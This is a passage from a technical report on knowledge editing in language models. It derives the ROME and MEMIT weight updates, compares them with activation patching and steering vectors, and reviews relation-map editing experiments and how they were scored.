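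With a vector $\Lambda$ of Lagrange multipliers for the constraint, setting the derivative to zero gives

$$\hat{W}KK^T = VK^T + \Lambda k^{*T}$$

The old matrix satisfies the same equation without the last term. Subtracting one from the other, and writing $C$ for $KK^T$, leaves

$$(\hat{W} - W)\,C = \Lambda k^{*T}, \qquad \hat{W} = W + \Lambda\,(C^{-1}k^*)^T$$

The constraint $\hat{W}k^* = v^*$ then determines $\Lambda$:

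$$\Lambda = \frac{v^* - Wk^*}{(C^{-1}k^*)\cdot k^*}$$

The change to $W$ is a rank-one matrix, the product of a column vector and a row vector. It may alter every entry of $W$, but it can change the output only along the direction $v^* - Wk^*$, the difference between the new value and the old one.

The formula no longer contains the unknown values $V$, and it depends on the old keys only through $C$. Meng and colleagues estimate $C$ from 100,000 keys, which they collect by running the model on Wikipedia articles. They use every token, so $C$ mostly describes ordinary words and few names of musicians. An average over the sample is enough, because multiplying $C$ by a constant does not change ROME's update. The matrix also has to be invertible, which for GPT-2 XL requires at least 6,400 independent keys, as Gupta and colleagues point out.

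### How the edit reaches other subjects

When the edited model reads about somebody else, a different key $k$ reaches the matrix. The update changes the output for that key by

$$\hat{W}k - Wk = \Lambda\,(C^{-1}k^*)\cdot k = \frac{(C^{-1}k^*)\cdot k}{(C^{-1}k^*)\cdot k^*}\,(v^* - Wk^*)$$

The edit changes the output for every key by the same vector as for Miles Davis, multiplied by a factor that depends on the key. The factor is 1 for $k = k^*$ and zero only for keys perpendicular to $C^{-1}k^*$.

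Take $k^* = (1, 0)$ for Miles Davis and $k = (0.8,\ 0.6)$ for a neighbor, say another trumpeter. If $C$ is the identity matrix, the fraction is simply $k^* \cdot k = 0.8$, so the neighbor receives 80 percent of the change. Now suppose that the two numbers in a key tend to rise and fall together, which gives

$$C = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0.5 \\ 0.5 & 1 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad C^{-1}k^* = \begin{pmatrix} 4/3 \\ -2/3 \end{pmatrix}$$

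For the neighbor, the numerator is $\tfrac{4}{3}\cdot 0.8 - \tfrac{2}{3}\cdot 0.6 = \tfrac{2}{3}$. The denominator is $\tfrac{4}{3}$, so the neighbor receives 50 percent.

The covariance does not reduce the edit's effect on every key near $k^*$. With this $C$, the key $(0.8,\ {-0.6})$ receives 110 percent of the change at $k^*$, the key for Miles Davis, even though it is just as similar to $k^*$ as $(0.8,\ 0.6)$ is. Among all changes to $W$ that give $k^*$ its new value, ROME's update causes the smallest sum of squared disturbances over the keys used to compute $C$. Those keys come from all the words in Wikipedia, so the total can be small even if the edit has a large effect on the few keys that belong to trumpeters.

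The edit carries over to a reworded prompt if the same fraction stays close to 1. In "The instrument that Miles Davis plays is the", for example, the key at "Davis" differs slightly from $k^*$. A good edit therefore needs large fractions for the edited name in many contexts and small fractions for similar names. Even a large fraction doesn't always change the answer for a similar name, because the later layers still have to turn the altered vector into a prediction. Half of the change may be too little to make "guitar" more probable than "trumpet".

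Hu, Cao and colleagues derived this fraction in *Knowledge in Superposition* (2024) and measured it in 11 models, from the smallest GPT-2 to Llama 3.1 8B. They show that it equals a normalized dot product of the two keys after whitening, which means multiplying each key by $C^{-1/2}$ to remove the correlations between its entries. For each layer, they computed the fraction for all pairs among 128 subjects from CounterFact. Most values were close to zero, but every layer of every model also had pairs with clearly larger ones. The values were more concentrated around zero in the larger models of a family and in the earlier layers of each model.

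Hu and colleagues' most striking example is a pair of Russian writers, Vladimir Mayakovsky and Vladimir Bukovsky. In the first layer, the fraction was above 0.95 in three sizes of GPT-2 and 1.00 in GPT-J. "Windows 8.1" and "Mac OS X 10.1" also reached 1.00 in GPT-J. The spelling of the names is a simpler explanation than the one Hu and colleagues give, which is that such pairs are closely related pieces of knowledge. In GPT-J the first MLP runs in parallel with the first attention step, so at the last token of a name it has no information about the earlier tokens. Two names that end in the same token therefore have the same key, whatever they refer to. ROME edits GPT-J at layer 5, where attention has already brought in the rest of the name, so these first-layer values probably exaggerate the risk for a real edit.

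The fractions also explain why repeated ROME edits interfere with each other. After $n$ edits, each key receives the sum of $n$ changes, each multiplied by its own fraction. ROME gives earlier edits no special protection, because $C$ stays the same and does not include the keys of edited facts. The first edit in a series has the most later changes added to it. Hu and colleagues call this overlap the fundamental reason why long series of edits fail. Because the fractions come from unedited models, they show that interference is unavoidable, but not how much of the damage it causes.

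### MEMIT: one target, several layers

MEMIT spreads the weight changes for a batch of edits across several layers, 3 to 8 in GPT-J and 6 to 10 in the 20-billion-parameter GPT-NeoX. Meng and colleagues do this to keep the change to each matrix small, because earlier work had found that smaller parameter changes make edits more robust.

For each fact $i$, MEMIT first looks for a target hidden state $z_i$ at the last of these layers, $L$. It adds a vector $\delta_i$ to the hidden state $h_i^L$ at the last subject token and adjusts $\delta_i$ by gradient descent until the model predicts the new object after a set of random prefixes:

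$$z_i = h_i^L + \delta_i, \qquad \delta_i = \arg\min_{\delta}\ \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} -\log P\big(o_i \mid x_j + \text{prompt}_i,\ h_i^L := h_i^L + \delta\big)$$

This differs little from ROME's search, because a layer adds its MLP output to the hidden state, so adding $\delta$ to either has the same effect on the layers above. In GPT-J the search takes 25 steps and limits $\delta_i$ to three quarters of the length of $h_i^L$. The formula contains no penalty for changing the subject's description, but *Joint Knowledge Editing for Information Enrichment and Probability Promotion* (2024), which adopts the original settings for GPT-J, lists a KL coefficient of 0.0625, so MEMIT's code probably includes one.

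MEMIT then goes through the layers from the lowest to the highest. At layer $l$ it asks the MLP to add

$$r_i^l = \frac{z_i - h_i^L}{L - l + 1}$$

to its present output. In GPT-J the divisors are 6, 5, 4, 3, 2 and 1. After changing a layer, MEMIT runs the model again, so that $h_i^L$ includes what the lower layers have already contributed. If every layer delivers what the formula asks for and nothing else changes, layer 3 supplies a sixth of the total. Layer 4 then supplies a fifth of the remaining five sixths, which is again a sixth, and so on. If a layer delivers less, the layers above it make up part of the difference.

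*On the Geometric Bottlenecks of Cross-Lingual Knowledge Editing* (2026) describes the numerator as shared by all the layers, with only the divisor changing. The formula does use the same expression for the numerator at every layer, but its value has to shrink from one layer to the next. If it kept its initial value, the six layers would together add 2.45 times the intended change.

### The least-squares update for many facts

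At each layer, MEMIT has to store $u$ new pairs in one matrix. Requiring an exact value for each of several thousand keys could force very large changes, so MEMIT drops ROME's constraint and adds the new pairs to the sum of squared errors:

$$\hat{W} = \arg\min_{W'}\Big(\sum_{\text{old}} \|W'k_i - v_i\|^2 + \sum_{\text{new}} \|W'k_i - v_i\|^2\Big)$$

Let $K_1$ hold the new keys and $R$ the changes $r_i^l$ that the layer should make to their values, one column per fact. Subtracting the condition for the old matrix from the condition for the new one, as before, gives

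$$\hat{W} - W = R\,K_1^T\,(C_0 + K_1K_1^T)^{-1}, \qquad C_0 = \lambda\,\mathbb{E}[kk^T]$$

The expectation is an average over 100,000 sampled keys, and $\lambda$ sets how much the old keys count relative to the new ones. Meng and colleagues set $\lambda$ to 15,000 for GPT-J and 20,000 for GPT-NeoX.

For a single fact with key $k^*$ and change $r$, the formula reduces to ROME's update multiplied by a number below one:

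$$(\hat{W} - W)\,k^* = \frac{s}{1+s}\,r, \qquad s = k^{*T}C_0^{-1}k^*$$

With the second matrix $C$ from the example above as $C_0$, $s$ is $\tfrac{4}{3}$. The edited key then receives 57 percent of the change and the neighbor 29 percent. The neighbor receives half as much as the edited key, as under ROME, but both receive less than under ROME. A larger $\lambda$ makes $s$ smaller and weakens the edit for every key. This fits the experiments in the MEMIT paper, where raising $\lambda$ improved specificity and fluency but reduced efficacy and the paraphrase score. The overall score was best with $\lambda$ near 10,000.

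Averaged over the sampled keys, $s$ equals the number of entries in a key divided by $\lambda$. In GPT-J this is 16,384 divided by 15,000, or about 1.1. For such a key, a layer would deliver only about half of the change the formula specifies. Names may well have a larger $s$ because they are rarer than ordinary words.

With several facts, the update is a sum of rank-one matrices, each a column vector times a row vector, with one matrix for each fact. Its rank can be as high as the number of facts, up to the size of a hidden state. That size is 4,096 in GPT-J, so a batch of 10,000 facts produces a rank of at most 4,096. A higher rank lets the matrix move different keys in different directions, such as Miles Davis towards the guitar and Gazi University towards Glasgow.

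An unedited subject now receives a mixture of these changes. If the edited keys are $(1, 0)$ and $(0, 1)$, with changes $r_1$ and $r_2$, and $C_0$ is the identity matrix, then each edited key receives half of its own change. An unedited subject with the key $(0.8,\ 0.6)$ receives $0.4\,r_1 + 0.3\,r_2$.

Meng and colleagues exclude batches that assign two objects to the same subject and relation, but a batch may still change two facts about one subject, such as Miles Davis's instrument and his birthplace. Both facts have the same key, and no matrix can return two different values for one key. The least-squares solution therefore gives that key a blend of the two changes, which is close to their average when $s$ is large. CounterFact hardly tests this case, because few of its records share a subject.

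### How different the two methods are

ROME and MEMIT differ in how strictly they enforce the new value and in how many layers they change. Gupta and colleagues separated these differences by running both methods on a single layer, using a more stable version of ROME. For single edits, the two methods had almost identical CounterFact results on GPT-2 XL and GPT-J. For batches, MEMIT on one layer worked for up to 1,024 facts on GPT-2 XL, 4,096 on GPT-J and 256 on Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters. For larger batches, spreading the edits over several layers helped on the two GPT models but not on Llama 2.

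They also derived a batch version of ROME, called EMMET, which requires the exact value for every new key:

$$\hat{W} - W = R\,\big(K_1^TC_0^{-1}K_1\big)^{-1}K_1^TC_0^{-1}$$

The inverse in the middle exists only if the new keys are independent, and it becomes numerically unstable when two of them are nearly alike. Gupta and colleagues therefore add 0.1 to each diagonal entry of the matrix before inverting it. With that addition EMMET no longer enforces the exact values, and its formula becomes

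$$R\,K_1^T\,(0.1\,C_0 + K_1K_1^T)^{-1}$$

which is MEMIT's update with a different weight on the old keys. It is no surprise, then, that they found the two methods to perform very similarly on batches of up to 10,000 facts.

Computing the targets takes most of MEMIT's time. For 10,000 edits of GPT-J, Meng and colleagues needed about six and a half hours to find the target vectors $z_i$ and less than an hour to update the matrices. The searches are independent, so they could run in parallel. ROME took more than twelve hours for the same facts, and its edits have to run in sequence because each one starts from the matrix the previous one produced.

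Later methods change how the update treats the keys it should preserve. *Rethinking Sequential Locate-Then-Edit* (2026) describes a sequential form of MEMIT that is equivalent to editing in one batch. This form updates the inverse matrix after each edit, so the keys of earlier edits are also preserved. AlphaEdit, as *μKE* (2025) describes it, projects the update onto the null space of $K_0K_0^T$, the directions in which the preserved keys have no component. Keys with no component in that space would receive none of the change. But if $K_0$ contains enough independent keys to make $K_0K_0^T$ invertible, as ROME requires, the null space contains only the zero vector. The projection can then allow an edit only if it also includes directions in which the preserved keys have very small components.

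## When a temporary edit and a weight edit do the same thing

Suppose a researcher runs ROME's search for Miles Davis but stops before the rank-one update. The search has found $v^*$, a vector that makes the model answer "guitar" when it replaces the MLP's output at "Davis". The researcher could insert $v^*$ whenever it was needed, which would be an activation edit at the last subject token. The rank-one update changes $W_{out}$ so that the MLP outputs $v^*$ at "Davis" without this intervention.

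### Offset, trigger and duration

ROME replaces $W$ (again short for $W_{out}$) with $W + \delta b^T$, where $\delta = v^* - Wk^*$ and $b = C^{-1}k^* / \big((C^{-1}k^*)\cdot k^*\big)$. This changes the output for every key $k$ by $\delta$ times the scalar $b \cdot k$.

An activation edit also adds a vector, but in place of $b \cdot k$ it has a switch, which the user sets to 1 at one token and leaves at 0 everywhere else. The two families therefore differ in how they find the offset, what triggers it, and how long it lasts:

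| Edit | How it finds the offset | What triggers it | How long it lasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inverted relation map | Pseudoinverse of an average Jacobian | The user's choice of prompt and token | One forward pass |
| REMEDI | A trained editor, from a sentence | The user's choice, or a scope detector's | One forward pass |
| ROME | Gradient descent for one fact | The match between a token's key and $b$ | Until somebody restores the weights |

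These choices can be made separately. Adding a vector to the MLP's output also adds it to the hidden state, so a researcher could replace $\delta$ with a relation map's $\Delta\mathbf{s}$ and get the weight edit $W + \Delta\mathbf{s}\,b^T$, which takes its offset from the relation map and its trigger from ROME. A benchmark that compares ROME with an inverted relation map changes all three choices at once, so a difference in scores can't be attributed to any one of them. Damage to neighbors, for example, depends heavily on the trigger.

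The weight edit also only approximates the temporary one. During the search, $z$ completely replaces the MLP's output, whatever prefix comes before the name. After the weight edit, the output equals $v^*$ only if the key equals $k^*$, which is an average that a given prompt's key may not match. Other tokens, such as "Miles" and "plays", may also receive a little of the offset.

### From a patch to a rank-one edit and back

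Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, derive a weight edit from a temporary one. They start from activation patching, which copies activations from one run of a model into another. In their version the copy covers a single direction. Take the prompts "The Eiffel Tower is in" and "The Colosseum is in", and let $u_A$ and $u_B$ be the inputs to $W$ at the last token of each name. For a direction $v$ of length one, the patched input is

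$$u_A' = u_A + \big((u_B - u_A)\cdot v\big)\,v$$

The patched activation has the Colosseum's value along $v$ and keeps the Eiffel Tower's value in every other direction. Distributed alignment search (DAS) finds $v$ by adjusting a direction with gradient descent until patching along it makes the model assign a higher probability to "Rome" than to "Paris".

This patch changes the key, whereas ROME changes the value that a key retrieves. Because $W$ is linear, however, the patch changes the MLP's output by a fixed vector:

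$$a = \big((u_B - u_A)\cdot v\big)\,Wv$$

The matrix $W + ab^T$ gives the same output at that token if $b \cdot u_A = 1$. ROME's trigger, with $u_A$ in place of $k^*$, meets this condition while disturbing other keys the least.

The patch and the weight edit are exactly equivalent at the patched token, but the new matrix also acts on all the other tokens, so the final predictions could still differ. Makelov and colleagues tested this on GPT-2 XL with 40 pairs of CounterFact facts from eight relations. They compared the two methods on the gap between the scores of the old and new objects, and on how often the model gave the new object. The results were close on both measures, and they call the differences negligible. However, both measures concern only the edited fact, not neighboring facts, which a permanent change could harm in ways a patch can't.

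The conversion from ROME to a patch is less exact. The patch's effect is limited by the unit length of $v$ and the distance between two real activations, so it can't produce changes as large as ROME's. Makelov and colleagues therefore allow $v$ to have any length and use the intervention $x - (v \cdot x)\,v$, which is exactly equivalent to the weight edit $W - (Wv)v^T$. For each ROME edit, they looked for a $v$ that matches both its offset and its trigger. One vector can match both because $W$ in GPT-2 XL maps 6,400 numbers to 1,600, so its nullspace, the part of the key space that doesn't affect the output, has at least 4,800 dimensions. The part of $v$ outside the nullspace determines the offset, which leaves the part inside free to adjust the trigger.

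In layers 20 to 35, these interventions came close to the ROME edits in the probability they gave the new object, the direction of the trigger vector (apart from its sign), and the total disturbance to the MLP's output. ROME's standard layer in GPT-2 XL lies just below this range. When the researchers removed the nullspace part of $v$, the new object gained less than a thousandth of the probability it could have gained.

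### Writing steering vectors into weights

Outside fact editing, researchers usually call an offset to a hidden state a steering vector. *From Weights to Activations*, a 2026 survey of steering, describes the simplest way to make one, which is to take the difference between a model's activations on two contrasting prompts, such as "Love" and "Hate". Most steering vectors change tone or behavior rather than a single fact, but the question of how to make them permanent is the same.

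*Does Fine-Tuning Undo Activation Steering?* (2026) distinguishes two cases. Steering may remove a direction $d$ of length one from the hidden state, replacing $h$ with $h - d(d \cdot h)$. This operation is linear, so the matrices that write to the hidden state can absorb it:

$$W' = W - dd^TW$$

Steering may instead add the same vector $d$ at every token, and the paper concludes that a weight edit can't have the same effect. A change to a weight matrix can't, because the matrix's output depends on its input, but a change to a bias vector can, because the layer adds the bias whatever the input. The MLPs of GPT-2 and GPT-J have biases. Adding Miles Davis's offset to one of them would be permanent, but it would push every token of every prompt towards "guitar". A fact edit needs to be triggered by particular inputs, which ROME achieves by making the change depend on the key.

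*Scalpel and Brush* (Koltcov, Ignatenko and colleagues, 2026) describes this dependence for single units. Each unit adds its own column of $W_{out}$, scaled by its activation, so an edit to some columns acts as a steering vector applied when those units are active. ROME adds a multiple of $\delta$ to every column, and the entries of $b$ set the multiples.

Other recent methods make the offset depend on the input. *WAQS* (2026) trains a probe, a small classifier, on hidden states and steers along its gradient. A linear probe's gradient is the same everywhere, but a quadratic probe's gradient is an affine function of the hidden state. *WAQS* folds this function into the weights, so the model needs no extra gradient computation for each token. *Steer2Edit* (2026) computes a separate mean difference for the output of each attention and MLP block and uses it to edit the weight components that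 produce that output.

*Weight Updates as Activation Shifts* (2026) derives a more general, first-order equivalence between weight changes and activation changes. Steering based on it came within 0.2 to 0.9 percent of the accuracy of full fine-tuning while training 0.04 percent of the parameters. According to the paper, the equivalence is local and may fail for large changes. For $W_{out}$, the equivalence at the MLP's output holds for changes of any size because nothing nonlinear comes between the matrix and that output, whereas a change to $W_{in}$ must first pass through the nonlinear function $\sigma$.

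*Transmuting prompts into weights* (2025) extends the idea to prompts, which it places on a continuum with activation vectors and weights. It looks for a way to condense the information in a prompt into a reusable weight update. In this report's terms, that is another way to find the offset.

### Success through a direction the model does not use

Makelov and colleagues' main concern is what a successful patch says about the unedited model. They explain the problem with a network of three hidden units. The input $x$ is one number, the weights into the hidden units are $(1, 0, 1)$, and the weights out of them are $(0, 2, 1)$. The hidden activations are therefore $(x, 0, x)$ and the output is

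$$0\cdot x + 2\cdot 0 + 1\cdot x = x$$

Only the third unit passes the input on. The first unit varies with the input, but its outgoing weight is zero, so it is disconnected. The second could affect the output, but it is dormant, because its activation is always zero.

When we patch from the input 5 into the input 1, the activations are $(5, 0, 5)$ and $(1, 0, 1)$, which differ by $(4, 0, 4)$. A patch along the third unit gives $(1, 0, 5)$ and the output 5, as it should. A patch along the first or second unit alone leaves the output at 1. But a patch along the diagonal between them, $v = (1, 1, 0)/\sqrt{2}$, adds $(2, 2, 0)$. The activations become $(3, 2, 1)$, and the output is $2\cdot 2 + 1 = 5$. This happens because the patch adds half of the difference in the first unit to the second unit, which has weight 2 in the output.

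A weight edit can exploit the same gap. Changing the outgoing weights from $(0, 2, 1)$ to $(4, 2, 1)$ is a rank-one edit with $a = 4$ and $b = (1, 0, 0)$. It also changes the output for 1 to 5, through a connection that previously had no effect. But the edit changes the output for 2 to 10 as well, because its trigger responds to every nonzero input.

In GPT-2 XL, the directions that DAS found for facts behaved like this diagonal. Patching along them often changed the answer, but removing their nullspace part eliminated the effect, and copying the whole MLP activation had a negligible effect. Makelov and colleagues give exact figures for another task, in which GPT-2 Small reads that Mary and John went to a store and has to complete "John gave a bottle of milk to" with "Mary". The model needs information about which name came first. They patched this information at the last token, in the MLP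 of layer 8 and in the hidden state after that layer. The first figure in each cell is the average reduction in the model's preference for the correct name. A reduction above 100 percent reverses the preference. The second figure is how often patching made the model predict the wrong name.

| What the patch copies | MLP activation | Hidden state |
|---|---|---|
| Everything | −8%; 0.0% | 123.6%; 54.8% |
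| The direction found by DAS | 46.7%; 4.2% | 140.7%; 74.8% |
| The same direction without its disconnected part | 13.5%; 0.2% | 127.5%; 63.1% |

Every direction in the hidden state affects some later component, so "disconnected" here means that a direction doesn't affect three attention heads known to copy the name. The researchers also ran the search on an MLP with random weights and added the resulting change to the real MLP's output, which had an even stronger effect. Such a direction can therefore exist even if the layer has learned nothing about the task.

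Edits to hidden states, such as those along a relation map, are less exposed to this problem. The low-rank pseudoinverse keeps only directions to which the object state is sensitive, so to first order it excludes disconnected directions, but it can still include dormant ones. For example, the object state could be sensitive to a direction along which real trumpeters and guitarists never differ. An edit along that direction would produce "guitar" without making Miles Davis's state any more like Cat Stevens's.

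### The reply by Wu and colleagues

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), who include the developers of DAS, reject the word "illusion" in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*. The disagreement is narrower than it appears from the titles, since Atticus Geiger also co-wrote the conference version of the original paper (Makelov, Lange and colleagues, 2024).

They first argue that the test also rejects the third unit, which everybody considers a faithful representation of the input. The part of $(0, 0, 1)$ that affects the output through the outgoing weights is $(0, 0.4, 0.2)$. Patching from 5 into 1 with this part alone gives 1.8, so only 20 percent of the effect remains. But Makelov and colleagues define a patch with a vector of length one, and this vector is shorter. After rescaling, the patch gives 5 and the whole effect remains. Wu and colleagues claim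 in a footnote that rescaling makes the result worse, but it actually improves it.

However, the correction doesn't fix the test. With rescaling, the suspicious diagonal also keeps its whole effect, and without rescaling it keeps 40 percent, twice as much as the third unit. The test can't distinguish a good direction from a bad one in a network with one output, so the case against the MLP in GPT-2 Small has to rely more on the whole-layer patch and the random weights.

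Wu and colleagues also argue that the small network can be seen as computing $x - x + x$, where the diagonal holds a genuine copy of the input and a second copy cancels it. Makelov and colleagues accept that rotating the hidden units makes the diagonal look like the natural carrier of the input. They answer that such a rotation in a real transformer would have to mix the activations of separate components, and that strong signals that cancel almost exactly are unlikely to be common. Both sides expect directions like the diagonal to be widespread in MLPs, so they disagree mainly about whether to count them as part of the model's mechanism.

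The criticism of the experiments is stronger. Wu and colleagues consider 4.2 percent changed predictions a null result. In their own runs, about 4 percent of predictions changed for the MLP and 70 percent for the hidden state. They point out that the preference measure can fall by half when a probability moves only from 0.505 to 0.5025. Makelov and colleagues defend the measure by arguing that several components usually contribute to an answer, so one component can matter even if it doesn't change the answer alone. In the fact experiments, Makelov and colleagues trained each direction on one pair and tested it on the same pair. Wu and colleagues object that such a direction may only reproduce the answer it was trained on and would probably fail on any other fact.

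That objection weakens the fact experiment as an account of how GPT-2 XL recalls landmarks, but it applies to ROME too. ROME also optimizes a vector to return one particular answer, and paraphrase prompts test that vector only on new wordings of the same fact. The objection applies less to relation maps and REMEDI, because researchers estimate them on some facts and test them on others.

The algebra linking patches to rank-one edits still holds after the reply, and so does its consequence for claims about storage. For a ROME edit to work at some layer, the key at "Davis" must differ enough from other keys, and the later layers must turn the offset into "guitar". Neither condition requires that this layer's $W_{out}$ supplied "trumpet" before the edit. Makelov and colleagues use this to explain why Hase and others could edit facts in layers where the facts did not seem to be stored. Likewise,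 a successful activation edit shows that later layers can use a vector, but not that the unedited model ever produces it.

Answering that requires observing the unedited model. Makelov and colleagues did this for the order of the names by measuring how much each component adds along the direction they had found in the hidden state. The amount depended on which name came first for only a few attention heads in layers 7 and 8, which earlier work had linked to the task, and not for the layer 8 MLP.

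## Experiments that change answers by inverting a relation map

A relation map can predict a model's answers correctly and still describe information that the model never uses. Hernandez and colleagues therefore tested whether the edits computed from their maps, $\Delta\mathbf{s} = W^{\dagger}(\mathbf{o}' - \mathbf{o})$, change the model's answers.

### The design

The dataset has 47 relations and about 11,000 facts. Twenty-six of the relations are factual, such as a company's chief executive, and 20 of those come from CounterFact. The others cover commonsense knowledge (the color of a fruit), language (the past tense of a verb) and bias (the gender a model associates with an occupation). The main model is GPT-J. GPT-2 XL and LLaMA-13B, an early Meta model, serve as checks.

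For each relation they ran 24 trials, estimating the map from a new random set of example facts each time. They tested the map only on facts that the model already answered correctly, which for GPT-J was about half the dataset. This restriction makes sense because an edit from "trumpet" to "guitar" starts from the state that predicts "trumpet". An edit succeeded if the first token of the new object became the model's top prediction. GPT-J answered too few facts correctly about the gender associated with university degrees for them to estimate that map, so its results cover 46 relations.

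### Success rates by relation

Averaged over relations, the edits succeeded in 81 percent of cases, while the maps' faithfulness averaged 59 percent. The causality score was at least 90 percent for 24 of the 46 relations and below 50 percent for six. The table gives a selection:

| Relation | Different objects | Facts GPT-J knew | Faithfulness (%) | Causality (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gender associated with an occupation | 2 | 10 | 98 | 100 |
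| Capital of a country | 24 | 16 | 88 | 99 |
| Currency of a country | 23 | 19 | 58 | 98 |
| Sport of an athlete | 5 | 244 | 76 | 94 |
| University a person attended | 69 | 41 | 64 | 91 |
| Country of a city | 21 | 18 | 44 | 89 |
| Instrument of a musician | 6 | 238 | 59 | 76 |
| Occupation of a person | 31 | 132 | 49 | 66 |
| Headquarters of a company | 163 | 316 | 21 | 49 |
| Chief executive of a company | 287 | 90 | 6 | 31 |
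| Father of a person | 968 | 206 | 7 | 28 |
| Constellation of a star | 31 | 276 | 41 | 27 |

The average of 81 percent weights every relation equally, whether it has 10 test facts or several hundred, and smaller relations tend to score higher. The 26 factual relations average 72 percent, and the other 20 average 92 percent. Weighting every fact equally lowers the average to about 73 percent. Chanin and colleagues similarly reported a success rate on GPT-J of 84 percent when they averaged over relations, but 70 to 74 percent, depending on the random split, when they pooled the facts.

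Relations with more faithful maps also had more successful edits. The correlation between faithfulness and edit success (causality) was 0.84 on GPT-J, 0.85 on GPT-2 XL and 0.83 on LLaMA-13B. But for GPT-J, Hernandez and colleagues had chosen $\beta$ to make the two scores agree, and at $\beta = 1$ the correlation was 0.58. When they chose the layer and rank for the highest faithfulness instead of the highest causality, the correlation was 0.74. The scores are clearly related, but the relationship is probably weaker than a correlation of 0.84.

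### Three comparison interventions

An edit could also succeed because the later layers copy whatever answer they find at the subject's position. In that case, writing "guitar" there would work just as well, and the relation map would be unnecessary. Hernandez and colleagues tested this by replacing the whole state at "Davis" with each of two vectors. The first was $\mathbf{o}'$, the final state from which the model predicts "guitar" for Cat Stevens. The second was the row for "guitar" in the output matrix, which the model compares with its final state to score that word. In graphs for selected relations, both replacements gave different results from the relation-map edit, which argues against simple copying.

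The third intervention inserted $\mathbf{s}'$, Cat Stevens's own state at the same layer. Hernandez and colleagues call this intervention an oracle and treat it as an upper bound, because the relation map is meant to reconstruct the relevant part of $\mathbf{s}'$. The success rates of the edit and the oracle rose and fell together across the layers in the graphs. The researchers conclude that the edit reliably recovers $\mathbf{s}'$ for these relations.

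Similar success rates are only weak evidence that the two edits have the same effect, because quite different states can both produce "guitar". After the oracle edit, the model should also give Cat Stevens's birthplace when asked for Miles Davis's, but after the low-rank edit it may still give Davis's own. Asking the edited model about birthplaces would have distinguished them, but the experiment tests only the relation that the edit targets.

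Another useful control would have been an edit computed from the map of a different relation. If the map for a country's largest city changed the answer about its capital just as often, the capital map's success would be little evidence that it is specific to capitals. This is plausible, because *The Structure of Relation Decoding Linear Operators in Large Language Models* applies maps to the subjects of other relations and concludes that the maps do not encode distinct relations.

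### Where the edits fail

GPT-J correctly names the chief executives of dozens of companies, but no linear method Hernandez and colleagues tried exceeded 6 percent faithfulness on this relation at any layer. Edits succeeded in 31 percent of cases. The results were similarly poor for people's fathers and mothers and for Pokémon evolutions. The model evidently gets these answers in a way that a single affine map doesn't capture.

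Hernandez and colleagues suggest that relations whose answers are names of people or companies may have too many possible answers for the model to encode linearly at one layer. Rohweder and colleagues give some evidence for this from Olmo 3, an open model with 7 billion parameters. They measured how strongly the model associates each answer with its subject after the neutral prompt "{} is known for". Across 28 relations, this measure correlated with faithfulness at 0.74, although it uses no information about the relation. Faithfulness was even lower than the measure predicted for fathers, mothers and chief executives, which are relations with hundreds of possible answers.

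But the number of answers can't be the whole explanation. Edits succeeded 99 percent of the time for superlatives, which have 79 different answers in the dataset, and 25 percent of the time for Pokémon evolutions, which have 44. A superlative follows from the adjective's form, but the name of an evolved Pokémon has to be memorized.

The model may also name some fathers correctly from the surname alone. Chanin and colleagues found that GPT-J names Clint Eastwood as the father of almost any invented person called Eastwood. A correct answer produced this way passes the filter for known facts even if the subject's state contains nothing about the father, and then the edit has no stored attribute to change.

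The constellation of a star is the only relation where edits did much worse than the map's predictions. Many star names contain an abbreviation of the constellation, such as "Cnc" for Cancer in "rho01 Cnc". One possible explanation is that the model copies the answer from the name to later tokens in the layers before the edit, where the name is still intact.

### Why an edit can succeed when the map predicts poorly

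For almost every relation, the causality score is higher than the faithfulness score, sometimes by a wide margin. GPT-J's map from cities to their countries matches the model's predictions 44 percent of the time, but edits computed from it succeed 89 percent of the time.

Predicting an answer with the map is harder than editing one. To predict, the map must produce an object state from the subject alone, accurately enough for the right word to outscore every other word in the vocabulary. The edit starts from two object states that the model computed, $\mathbf{o}$ for the old answer and $\mathbf{o}'$ for the new one, and uses the map only to find the change in the subject that moves the object state from $\mathbf{o}$ towards $\mathbf{o}'$. The model's own layers then process the altered subject and can turn a roughly correct state into a definite answer, whereas nothing corrects an error in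 the map's prediction.

The prompt also helps the edit by supplying the relation. Rohweder and colleagues tested how much a map's prediction depends on the relation by splitting the maps for Olmo 3 into the constant $b$ and the subject term $\beta W\mathbf{s}$. They used 22 countries whose capital is not their largest city. The complete map for capitals predicted 12 of the capitals correctly. When they replaced its subject term with the one from the map for largest cities, it still predicted 12 correctly, and the constant alone predicted none. The constant therefore seems to specify the relation, while the subject term supplies information about the country that works for either relation.

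In an edit, the constant cancels, and the words "The capital of" serve its function instead. This explanation is an inference from the results of Rohweder and colleagues, who tested only predictions, not edits, on two pairs of relations.

When a relation has few possible answers, an edit may also succeed merely by weakening the old answer. If the only answers are "man" and "woman", weakening one will usually produce the other. Hernandez and colleagues report a random-guess baseline for faithfulness but none for causality, so the 100 percent for gender and occupation is hard to interpret. Weakening the old answer can't explain the 98 percent for currencies, because an edit that weakens "yen" still leaves 22 other answers.

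### What first-token scoring hides

Both scores compare only the first token of the object. This is harmless for 26 of the relations, where no two objects begin with the same token in any of the three models. In GPT-J, the first token identifies an average of 93 percent of the objects across all relations.

Universities are a clear exception, because so many of their names begin with "University of". The 69 universities in the dataset have only 37 different first tokens. An edit meant to change the University of Oxford to the University of Michigan could do nothing and still count as a success, because both names begin with "University". The 91 percent score for this relation is therefore unreliable unless the old and new objects had different first tokens, which the paper does not mention. Rohweder and colleagues found that Olmo 3 answered "University" for 54 of the 91 people.

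Parents' names overlap even more. The names of the 968 fathers start with 400 different tokens in GPT-J, so when the right father is called John, a map or an edit is scored as correct for any father called John. The scores for fathers are still very low, and scoring full names could only lower them.

LLaMA's tokenizer splits years into digits, so the first token of every presidential birth year in the dataset is "1". Hernandez and colleagues therefore left the two relations about years out of their LLaMA results.

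Chanin and colleagues score a complete object by the lowest probability among its tokens, which avoids penalizing long names. This better tests whether the edit produces a particular university. It made little difference on GPT-J, because almost all of that model's correct answers were single tokens, but Llama 2 got many longer answers right.

### Tuning and replication

Hernandez and colleagues estimated each map on one set of facts and tested it on others, but they do not mention using separate facts to choose the layer and rank with the highest causality. If they searched on the test facts, the reported scores are somewhat too high, and relations with few facts are affected most. The test for capitals, for example, uses 16 countries in each trial, so one country changes a trial's score by about six percentage points. The 24 trials reduce some of this noise, but they all draw on the same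 24 countries.

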